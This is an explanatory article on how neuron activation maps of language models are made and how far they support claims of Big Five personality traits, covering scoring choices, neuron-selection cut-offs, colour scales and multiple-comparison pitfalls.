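# Neuron activation maps as evidence of personality traits in language models

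## What are neuron activation maps and personality traits in a language model?

A neuron activation map shows how strongly the units inside a neural network respond to an input. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to which concepts. Some have also used them to look for personality traits.

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher records how every neuron in a model responds to the sentence "I love meeting new people" and then to "I prefer to spend the evening alone". The researcher plots the differences in a heatmap with one row per layer and one column per neuron, where a bright cell marks a neuron that responded more to the sociable sentence. A few dozen cells are bright, and the researcher labels them "extraversion neurons" in the caption.

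The grid shows a difference between two sets of numbers. The caption makes the further claim that extraversion, a trait psychologists define for people, is located in those particular cells. To judge whether the grid supports that claim, we need to know what a neuron in such a model is and what it could mean for a model to have a trait.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list's current values to compute an update, which it adds to those values. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

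In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list at "people" can pick up something from "love" and "meeting". The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. In the Llama models, which Meta publishes and which many personality studies use, neuron *i* computes

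$$a_i = \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the rescaled residual-stream vector at one token, and *g_i* and *u_i* are the neuron's weight vectors, set during training. The first factor works as a gate. It is close to zero when *x · g_i* is strongly negative and close to *x · g_i* when that is strongly positive. The product, *a_i*, is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds *a_i* times a third fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution is proportional to its activation.

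Papers differ in which value they record as a neuron's activation. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, record only the gate factor. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, record the value before the non-linear function. Either value can be high while the neuron's contribution is small or negative, because the contribution also depends on the size and sign of the second factor. A bright cell in a map of gate values therefore doesn't show what the neuron added.

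Llama-3-8B, the main model in both of those studies, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so a ten-token sentence produces about 4.6 million activations. Any readable map shows only a small selection of them.

The word "neuron" sometimes also refers to a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is different from an MLP neuron. For example, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, analyse the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. A coordinate has no weights or gate. Its value is the sum of what all earlier layers have added to it, so a finding about coordinate 2,000 has no bearing on MLP neuron 2,000. Below, "neuron" means an MLP neuron.

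### The Big Five

Most of this research borrows its traits from the Big Five, the standard description of human personality along five dimensions. Psychologists started from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people develop words for the important differences between them, and looked for groups of adjectives that go together when people rate themselves and others. Pairs of these adjectives describe the low and high ends of each trait: silent and talkative for extraversion, uncooperative and cooperative for agreeableness, lazy and hardworking for conscientiousness, easygoing and anxious for neuroticism, and uncreative and creative for openness.

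Questionnaires score respondents on each dimension. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, its successor the BFI-2 has 60, and the IPIP-NEO has 300. Respondents rate statements such as "I am the life of the party", usually from 1 to 5. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, but agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so the scorer reverses ratings for items of the second kind before averaging.

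In people, personality scores measure lasting characteristics. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, quote a definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that observers infer from patterns of behaviour, attitudes, feelings and habits. The scores also predict life outcomes. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies that link the Big Five to mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. The scores are much weaker predictors of a specific act on one occasion, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20.

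The lexical origin of these traits makes them hard to identify in a language model. The Big Five summarise which descriptions go together in human language, so a model trained on human language will learn much of that structure whether or not it has anything like a personality.

### Four things "the model represents extraversion" can mean

The weakest interpretation of an activation map is that the model processes trait words. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units inside language models, lists a unit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that responds to the word "traits". Its activation is 32.33 in a passage about assessing personality traits and 33.34 in a line of C++ code, where "traits" is a programming term. A map made only from psychology texts would have made this unit look like a personality detector.

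A model may also recognise a trait in a text, even when the text contains no trait words, as when it takes "I love meeting new people" as a sign of an extravert. Current models are reasonably good at this. In *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial models scored people's Big Five traits from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores agreed with the people's own questionnaires about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by others who know them. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* describes accuracy in earlier work, mostly on social media posts, as modest.

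A model can also portray a trait, such as by writing as an extravert would when a prompt asks for it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested this with prompts that used 104 adjectives to set a trait to one of nine levels. Models filled in the IPIP-NEO questionnaire under 2,250 such profiles, and the largest model of each family also wrote social media posts under the same profiles. A separate text-analysis tool then rated the personality in the posts. The questionnaire scores and the ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, against 0.38 in comparable human data.

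On the strongest reading, a model with a personality trait has a stable disposition of its own, which shows across situations without anyone asking for it. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six features that psychologists expect of a human trait. It is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it differs between individuals, influences behaviour and is a fitting summary of that behaviour. The paper reviews the evidence on each feature and concludes that language models fully meet none of them. It is a position paper, and it calls the evidence on stability over time inconclusive, so its conclusion rests partly on a lack of clear evidence.

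A neuron can take part in one of these without taking part in the others. In the heatmap example, the model reads "I love meeting new people" in a sentence someone else wrote. Its activations can be evidence of word processing or recognition, but they provide little evidence of whether the model itself is outgoing. Deng and colleagues record activations while the model answers questions under an instruction to be extraverted or introverted, so they are studying portrayal.

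Even researchers who draw this distinction can easily misapply it. Harada and Hamada could identify which Big Five trait a questionnaire item belongs to starting about a fifth of the way up the network, whereas Cintas and colleagues found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. Harada and Hamada attribute this gap mainly to models recognizing traits in early layers and portraying them in late ones. But neither experiment involved portrayal, since Cintas and colleagues also had their models read ready-made statements, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", and recorded activations at the last token. The gap may come more from what each group measured. Harada and Hamada looked for the first layer where a simple classifier can tell five traits apart, while Cintas and colleagues looked for the layers where statements that fit a persona are furthest from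 statements that do not.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

The most direct tests of whether models have dispositions of their own date from 2025 onward, and they usually compare a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior elsewhere. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-control. They then used tasks adapted from psychology to test the models for risk-taking (a card game), social bias (a word-association test), honesty (confidence ratings), and sycophancy, or giving way to the user's opinion (moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees). About 24% of the links between trait scores and task results were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human research predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception,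 with 82% of its links in that direction. Prompting models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

One reply is that the Big Five predict single acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and added questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, these narrower questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with a mean correlation of 0.40 over the risk, honesty and sycophancy tasks. The best Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks, with confidence intervals that included zero. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the agreement disappeared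 for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias. So some of the apparent self-knowledge came from the model having its earlier answers in the conversation.

Another reply is that the problem comes from describing models with vocabulary developed for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about chatbot behaviours such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though this figure is uncertain because the study covered only 25 models.

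The questionnaires partly measure a model's tendency to give high or low numbers regardless of an item's content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) showed this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* by comparing ordinary items with reverse-worded ones. Someone who scores high on neuroticism should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so respondents with higher raw averages on one kind of item should have lower averages on the other. The correlation between the two averages was −0.82 in 20,993 people but +0.68 in 56 models. Models that gave high numbers to one kind of item tended to give high numbers to the other, and five models gave the same number to every item. Across the five traits, this bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

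There is also evidence for stable profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated questionnaires carry information specific to each model, though less of it carries over from one language to another. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) finds fairly stable trait profiles but doesn't check them against behaviour. Neither contradicts Meyer and colleagues, since a habit of choosing high numbers is also stable. The best case for taking the scores seriously is still the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in revised form in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. In that study, however, the same persona prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the high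 correlation between them is evidence that the model portrays a persona consistently.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes measuring traits from a model's activations instead of a questionnaire, because questionnaire scores shift with small changes of wording. The activation measurements are steadier, but they could still reflect any of the four things above.

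### Five claims about a neuron

"Extraversion neurons" can also be a stronger or weaker statement about the neurons themselves. Neuroscientists have met the same problem with recordings from brains, and *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) sets out the criteria they generally apply. Adapted to a trait and an MLP neuron, and with location added at the end, they give five claims:

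1. The neuron responds. Its activation differs between "I love meeting new people" and the comparison sentence.
2. It carries information about the trait. Over many sentences, including ones that played no part in choosing the neuron, its activation helps to tell high extraversion from low.
3. It is specific to the trait. The difference persists when the researcher holds fixed whatever tends to accompany extraversion in text, such as cheerful wording or talk of parties.
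4. The model uses it. Changing the activation changes what the model does with the trait.
5. The trait is localised there. A small, identifiable and stable set of neurons specifically produces its expression.

The heatmap in the opening example supports the first claim, for two sentences. Its caption suggests the fifth.

Showing that a neuron responds specifically to one property requires ruling out others that vary with it. For example, a brain cell may seem to track how uncertain an animal is about the tilt of a pattern when it only tracks how faint the pattern is. To check, the experimenter has to keep the contrast fixed and see whether the response still follows the uncertainty. A similar problem arises with a language model unit that *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) selects as a marker of conscientiousness. Its strongest activations fall mainly on syntactic boundaries, where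 phrases and sentences meet. The unit could be responding to sentence structure, or the model could be gathering the meaning of a clause at its end. The list of top tokens does not show which explanation is correct.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a criterion from the philosopher Harding, which requires the system to use the information in a pattern of activations to perform the task in question. Tying the criterion to a task matters a good deal for personality, because a model might rely on a neuron when it names the trait in a questionnaire item but not when it writes in character.

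The claims are only roughly ordered by strength. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that researchers do not test such criteria in any fixed order, and a neuron can pass a later test while failing an earlier one. For example, switching off a neuron that handles punctuation would change all of the model's prose, including its extraverted prose. Showing that the model uses a neuron to express a trait also doesn't show that the trait is located there. If boosting one neuron makes the model chattier, boosting thousands of others may have the same effect, and a different set of trait sentences might have picked out those instead.

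## How is an activation map made from trait-expressing sentences?

A ten-token sentence produces millions of activations, but a readable map has room for perhaps a few thousand cells. To reduce the activations to a map, a researcher has to choose which sentences to compare, where in the model to record, how to score the neurons, which neurons to keep, and how to arrange and colour the cells. Each choice can change which neuron stands out.

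### Choosing the sentences

Every neuron has some activation on every sentence, so saying that a neuron responds to extraversion makes sense only in comparison with something else. Published studies use quite different comparisons.

Harada and Hamada compare the BFI-2 items for one trait with the items for the other four. Some items are reverse-worded, so "Tends to be quiet" counts as an extraversion item. A neuron that scores well in this comparison may therefore respond to the topic of sociability, and its score doesn't show whether it separates extraverts from introverts.

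Comparing the two ends of one trait avoids that problem. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, had a language model write pairs of sentences with the same situation and structure that differ only in how the person behaves. They used the pairs to select sparse autoencoder features, which are units of a second network trained to represent a model's activations with only a few units active at a time, but the same pairs would work for neurons. Deng and colleagues use longer texts, each a personality description followed by a question about a concrete situation, such as whether to lend a friend money set aside for a holiday. Their dataset has about 36,000 of these texts per trait, all written with ChatGPT. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, take 1,000 questions per trait from the same dataset and add a description drawn at random from 80 for the high end of the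 trait or 80 for the low end.

The loosest comparison is between a model assigned a personality and the same model assigned none. In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) use a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model, for example, that it is deeply introverted. They then subtract the model's activations without the instruction from its activations with it. The difference therefore includes changes that any persona would cause.

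### From a sentence to one number per neuron

The researcher next runs the model on each sentence and records the activations. A neuron has one activation per token, but most scores require one per sentence, so reducing them to a single value loses some information.

In language models of this kind, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The sentences "I love meeting new people" and "I prefer to spend the evening alone" therefore produce identical activations at the word "I". Only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence, so many studies record those. But if a neuron has an activation of 6 at "love" and 0 at the other four words of the first sentence, recording the last token gives 0, averaging over the tokens gives 1.2, and taking the highest value gives 6. Zhang and colleagues take the highest value, which catches brief responses but also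 favours longer sentences, because they have more chances to produce a high value.

The "last token" can also be the end of a longer prompt rather than the end of the trait sentence. Harada and Hamada place each questionnaire item inside a prompt that asks the model to classify it and ends by listing the five trait names. They record at the end of this prompt, when the model is about to name a trait, so some of the activity they find may come from preparing the answer. Zheng and colleagues also record at the end of a prompt, just before the model starts its response in character. Deng and colleagues count over all the tokens in the model's response, so a long response has more weight than a short one.

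A map also depends on where in the layer activations are recorded, so four maps of "layer 18" could show four different quantities. Zheng and colleagues record an MLP neuron's full activation, which is the product of the gate and a second factor. Deng and colleagues record only the gate, and Harada and Hamada record a value from before the non-linear function. Allbert and colleagues record residual-stream coordinates instead of MLP neurons.

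### Four ways to score a neuron

Let $a_j(s)$ be the number recorded for neuron *j* on sentence *s*. Let *H* be the set of trait sentences, *L* the comparison set, and $n_H$ and $n_L$ their sizes. The simplest score is the difference in means:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{s \in H} a_j(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{s \in L} a_j(s)$$

Allbert and colleagues use the difference in activation, measured in each neuron's own units. A neuron with generally large activations can therefore show a large difference without being a reliable sign of the trait.

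The difference in firing rate ignores size. It counts how often the neuron is above zero in each set:

$$\delta_j = \Pr(a_j > 0 \mid H) - \Pr(a_j > 0 \mid L)$$

Deng and colleagues compute the two rates over generated tokens and call a neuron personality-related if the rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. Because the rates count only whether an activation is above zero, a neuron whose activation goes from −0.01 to 0.01 on every token gets the highest possible score, and one that goes from 5 to 50 gets zero.

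Cohen's *d* divides the difference in means by the typical spread within the two sets, where $s_H$ and $s_L$ are their standard deviations:

$$d_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sqrt{(s_H^2 + s_L^2)/2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the averages lie one standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

Average precision treats the neuron as a detector. The researcher ranks all sentences from the highest activation to the lowest. At each trait sentence, the researcher works out what share of the sentences down to that point are trait sentences, and then averages these shares:

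$$\mathrm{AP}_j = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{s \in H} \frac{\text{trait sentences ranked at or above } s}{\text{all sentences ranked at or above } s}$$

A neuron scores 1 if its activation is higher on every trait sentence than on any comparison sentence. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, ranked neurons in language models this way for concepts such as "bird", and Harada and Hamada apply the method to traits. The score depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. A neuron that is always less active on extraverted sentences than on comparison sentences gets a low score, even though it separates the two sets perfectly.

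In a large sample, a neuron unrelated to the trait has an average precision close to the share of trait sentences. This chance score is about 0.5 when the two sets of sentences are the same size, and about 0.2 with the BFI-2, where each trait has 12 of the 60 items.

### Four sentences and three neurons

The numbers below are invented. They give the activations of three neurons on two extraverted sentences and two introverted ones.

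| Sentence | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I love meeting new people" | 8.6 | 6.0 | 0.02 |
| "I talk to strangers on trains" | 8.2 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| "I prefer to spend the evening alone" | 9.0 | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| "I keep quiet at parties" | 7.0 | −0.4 | −0.02 |

The four scores come out as follows:

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
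| Difference in means | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Difference in firing rate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.39 | 0.89 | 4.24 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1 |

If the researcher plots the raw activations for the extraverted sentences, Neuron A is by far the brightest on average, with values above 8 on both of them. But it is about as active on the introverted sentences, and its highest value is for the sentence about an evening alone.

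If the researcher instead keeps only the neuron with the largest difference in means (top-*k* selection with *k* = 1), the map shows neuron B. B's difference is seven times A's, but almost all of that difference comes from one sentence. B's activation is lower on "I talk to strangers on trains" than on the sentence about the evening alone. B could be responding to the word "love".

A third option is to scale each neuron separately, so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest 1. Going down the table, neuron C has the values 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and neuron B has 1, 0.03, 0.16 and 0. This scaling makes C look like a clear extraversion neuron because it hides the fact that C's activations span only 0.04. C adds very little to the residual stream unless the fixed vector that its activation multiplies is very long. Its perfect average precision is also weak evidence, since a random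 ordering of four sentences achieves that one time in six.

All three pictures come from the same twelve numbers. One shows which neuron is most active, another shows which changes most, and the third shows which changes most consistently. Each is reasonable to show, but a caption is misleading if it describes one of these results as another.

### How many neurons to keep

Thousands of neurons in a real model can pass a seemingly strict threshold. Zheng and colleagues found that 40.5% of the neurons in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B had Cohen's *d* beyond 0.8 in either direction for openness. The average over the five traits was 28.9%. For each trait, more than a fifth of the layer's neurons would count as personality neurons if a large effect were the only requirement.

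They therefore also require the difference in means to be in the top 0.5%, which leaves about 72 neurons per layer. In the two cases where the criteria disagreed most, over 96% of the neurons with top differences also had a large *d*. So neurons like B, with a large but unreliable difference, are rare in these data, and the cut-off on size alone would select nearly the same neurons. Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold on *d* to 0.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B because its differences were generally weaker.

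The number of "trait neurons" therefore depends largely on the cut-off the researcher chooses. For high openness in Llama-3-8B, the 10-point rule of Deng and colleagues marks 28,193 neurons, and the stricter rule of Zheng and colleagues marks 728. In a single paper, Harada and Hamada plot the top 1,000 neurons by layer, compare traits on the top 10%, and intervene on the top 30%. *ExpertLens* (2025), which looks for neurons that detect everyday concepts such as "dog", explicitly varies the cut-off, using average precisions from 0.5 to 0.9.

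Selecting the top neurons also guarantees a striking map, because the map shows only neurons with high scores, and some neurons would score high by chance.

### Arranging and colouring

MLP neurons have no natural order. Swapping neurons 5 and 9,000 in the same layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's output. Two bright cells next to each other are therefore no more related than two at opposite ends of the row. Researchers often sort the columns by score, which makes a map easier to read but produces a smooth gradient from red to blue even if the scores are random.

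If a few activations are enormous, a linear colour scale can give nearly all the others the same shade. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a largest value of 2,622 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. On a linear scale with 256 shades running up to 2,622, each shade covers about 10 units. The hundredth-largest value was 10.6, so nearly all of the tens of thousands of smaller values would have the darkest shade.

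These very large activations carry almost no information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B they always occur in the same two coordinates, 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, the model's accuracy on a set of standard tests barely changed, from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting them to zero cut accuracy to 36.75%, so the model does need them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that strings of five random tokens could trigger them in a small Llama model.

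Massive activations can still dominate the map when it plots differences instead of raw values. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 across texts with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 unrelated sentences on each side, the two averages for the largest activation would differ by about 20 by chance alone, compared with 0.04 for the typical coordinate. Punctuation can create an even larger false difference. This model has its massive activations at the first full stop, which is also the last token in "I love meeting new people." If the extraverted sentences end in full stops and the introverted ones do not, coordinate 1,415 or 2,533 will look like the strongest extraversion unit in the model.

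How much of this applies depends on the model. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B, the model used in most of the personality studies here. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, so a map of last tokens would not include them. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found none in one version of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that in Google's Gemma models they depend on the marker that programs usually place at the start of a text.

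A map of MLP neurons can have the same problem. Mao and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B to the MLP of its second layer, mostly to neuron 1,417. On the first token of almost any text, that neuron would have a larger activation than any other in its layer.

A researcher can deal with this by capping the colour scale at, say, the 99th percentile, by leaving out those coordinates, or by dividing each unit by its own standard deviation. This last option brings back the problem of neuron C.

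### A map that looks like a brain scan

Allbert and colleagues published one of the clearest examples of a personality map. They used a list of 179 traits, each with its own system prompt, and a version of Llama 3 8B without the usual safety training. They recorded activations from layer 18 on 1,500 varied requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They chose that layer because it seemed to have the most influence on how the model expressed personality.

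The picture has two panels, one for "content" (satisfied) and one for "depressed". Each panel arranges the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates in a two-dimensional image and shows how far each moves from its value without a personality prompt. Colours closer to red mark larger changes. The panels look like a pair of brain scans, and the paper makes this comparison, citing neuroimaging studies that decoded emotions from patterns of activity across several brain regions.

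Neighbouring points in a brain scan represent neighbouring tissue. The 4,096 coordinates in an activation map are a list with no spatial arrangement, so the row length determines which ones appear above and below each other. In rows of 64, coordinate 1,000 has coordinates 936 and 1,064 above and below it. In rows of 128, it has 872 and 1,128. Changing the layout can therefore turn a bright patch into a stripe or scattered dots without any change in the model.

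Allbert and colleagues state that the axes do not correspond to specific features and that each pixel stands for a group of coordinates. The caption does not specify how the values in a group are combined, which affects the result. If one coordinate rises by 3 and its neighbour falls by 3, averaging the changes gives 0, while averaging their sizes gives 3. With either method, the image does not show the value of any single coordinate or neuron.

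They interpret the panels cautiously. Similarities between the panels "might suggest" regions involved in encoding personality in general, and differences "could point to" adaptations for one trait. They say the largest differences seem to occur in the middle layers, and present this as an initial observation. But calling them "regions" assumes that places in the image are places in the model. The similarities could also have explanations unrelated to personality. Both panels subtract the same baseline, so any effect a system prompt has regardless of its content appears in both. A massive activation would also appear in both if the recorded tokens included one.

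The analogy partly holds. Studies that decode emotions from brain activity use the whole pattern, and a classifier trained on the 4,096 numbers could decode traits the same way. The classifier would work equally well with the numbers in any order, so its success would be evidence about the pattern but would not show that the patches in the image are meaningful.

### Other common pictures

A token heatmap colours each word of a text by one neuron's activation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, shows an example for a neuron that tracks position in the sentence, with blue for negative values and red for positive ones. Heatmaps are a good way to catch a supposed extraversion neuron that activates at every comma. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the texts, and the survey notes that researchers often judge visualisations by a few examples.

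A histogram shows how one neuron's values are spread over many tokens, so unlike a heatmap cell, it can show how far two conditions overlap. Deng and colleagues plot neuron 12,975 in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, which they compare to the "sentiment neuron" that other researchers reported in 2017. Most of its values are above zero when the model plays an agreeable person and below zero, in a narrow peak, when it plays a disagreeable one. The narrowness of the negative peak probably means little, because the gate function maps all negative inputs to values between about −0.28 and zero. The histogram also covers only one of the roughly 20,000 neurons that passed the selection for each trait.

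Results for Llama-3-8B differ on which layers have the most selected neurons. Deng and colleagues find personality neurons mainly in the deeper layers, while Harada and Hamada find two bands, at layers 6–11 and 16–19. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, find the most in the middle layers, even though they use the same dataset and 10-point rule as Deng and colleagues. It is unclear why these two results differ, but the selection procedure may be part of the reason, because Wei and colleagues select neurons separately for each of 30 topics, such as technology or the arts, and the counts change with the topic. Zheng and colleagues take the top 0.5% of neurons in every layer they use, so their counts per layer could not show any concentration.

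Scatter plots compress thousands of activations into two numbers per point. A point usually stands for a sentence, and sometimes for a trait or topic, but never for a neuron. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the weighted combinations of activations that vary the most. UMAP and t-SNE arrange points nonlinearly to keep those with similar activations close together. In the PCA plots of Zheng and colleagues, high-trait and low-trait samples form separate clusters from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B onwards. This is evidence of a consistent difference between the two sets, but it doesn't show whether ten neurons or ten thousand produce it.

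The absence of clusters is weak evidence too. In the UMAP plots of Harada and Hamada, the five traits are most distinct in the early and middle layers and blur together in later ones. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can identify the trait even in the final layers, so the activations there contain information that the two-dimensional plots lose.

Distances in such plots need similar care. Wei and colleagues report that topics within one trait can lie as far apart as different traits do, and conclude that the situation matters about as much as the trait. But before running PCA, they set every neuron that missed the 10-point threshold to zero. If a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in two topics, but its difference between the trait's two ends is 10.1 points in the first and 9.9 in the second, it counts as 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second. This makes the topics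 look further apart than they are. Allbert and colleagues used three methods on the same activations to list the five traits closest to a cluster of harmful ones such as "sadistic" and "murderous". With PCA, the closest were competitive, confident, determined, bold and tenacious. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP listed any of those five, but both listed machiavellian, manipulative and vindictive.

### What a caption has to state

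A reader can check a map only if its caption makes the choices visible. For the heatmap of "extraversion neurons" in the opening example, an adequate caption might be:

> This map shows the difference in mean activation between 200 extraverted and 200 introverted sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two sets are matched for situation, length and punctuation. A neuron's activation is the product of its gate and second factor at the last word of each sentence. The 40 neurons shown are those with the largest Cohen's *d*, out of 458,752, on a separate set of sentences, and they appear in order of *d*. Values are in units of each neuron's standard deviation. The colour scale is linear and ends at ±3, and five values fall outside it. Layers are numbered from 0.

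Such a caption describes a measurement and applies the word "extraversion" only to the sentences. It should specify how the layers are numbered because Allbert and colleagues say their model has 31 layers when it has 32, probably because they number them from 0 to 31, so their layer 18 may be the nineteenth. For a folded image like theirs, the caption would also need the width of the grid, the order of the coordinates and the rule for combining them into pixels. With those details, another researcher could redraw the image at a different width and see which patches remain.

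## Could the pattern be chance?

Even if a caption fully explains how a researcher made a map, the bright cells could be due to chance. Any two sets of sentences differ in many small ways, and a model has so many neurons that some will be more active on one set than the other almost regardless of how the sentences are divided.

Researchers usually guard against chance findings with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron is unrelated to the trait. They often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. For one neuron named in advance, that means a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing many neurons creates the multiple-comparisons problem. A researcher who tests all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B should expect 5% of them, or about 22,900, to pass even if none is related to the trait.

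### The best of 458,752 unrelated neurons

The problem is worst when there are few sentences, as with the 60 BFI-2 items that Harada and Hamada used to select their neurons. For example, a researcher might measure how well each neuron separates the 12 extraversion items from the other 48.

A convenient score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, the researcher lowers a cut-off from the highest activation to the lowest and plots the share of trait items above it against the share of comparison items above it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen trait item has a higher activation than a randomly chosen comparison item. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives about 0.5. In the earlier example with invented numbers, neuron B's activation was higher on the extraverted sentence in three of the four pairs, so its AUC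 is 0.75.

If a neuron is unrelated to the trait, the 12 extraversion items are equally likely to fall anywhere in its ranking of the 60. Its AUC then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_H+n_L+1}{12\,n_H\,n_L}} = \sqrt{\frac{61}{12 \times 12 \times 48}} = \sqrt{\frac{61}{6912}} \approx 0.094$$

If the AUC is normally distributed, the best 1,000 of the 458,752 neurons, or the top 0.218%, should be at least 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. By chance alone, they would all have AUCs above about 0.5 + 2.85 × 0.094 = 0.77. The single best neuron, one in 458,752, would be 4.59 standard deviations above the mean, with an AUC of about 0.93.

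The normal approximation slightly overestimates AUCs this far from the mean, because an AUC cannot exceed 1. The exact distribution gives about 0.76 for the cut-off and 0.90 for the best neuron. Under either calculation, a search of this size would produce, by chance alone, a neuron that ranks an extraversion item above another item nine times out of ten, which could be mistaken for a discovery.

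These figures also assume that the neurons are independent, but many of them rise and fall together because neurons in one layer all take input from the same residual stream. This correlation leaves the expected number of false alarms at 22,900 but makes the actual number much less predictable. One meaningless division of the items might produce 5,000 passing neurons and another 60,000, so finding 60,000 would not by itself rule out chance. Correlation also tends to lower the highest score expected by chance, because the search contains fewer separate attempts. If the neurons came in groups of 100 identical copies, there would be only about 4,600 separate attempts, and the highest chance score would be about 0.83 on the normal approximation.

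With 200 sentences on each side, the standard deviation falls to 0.029, and the best of 458,752 independent neurons would reach only about 0.63 by chance. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the results of some of the larger studies. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, found Cohen's *d* beyond 0.8 in more than a quarter of one layer's neurons. Even if only their 80 personality descriptions for each end of a trait count as independent, chance values of *d* have a standard deviation of about √(2/80) = 0.16, so 0.8 is five standard deviations from zero. Their two sets of prompts do differ in some way that affects the neurons, though that difference need not be the trait.

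### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Neuroscience had this problem earlier. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

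A scanner of this kind measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Bennett and colleagues tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest. They required p < 0.001 and at least three adjoining voxels, but did not correct for the number of tests. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller active region appeared in its spinal column.

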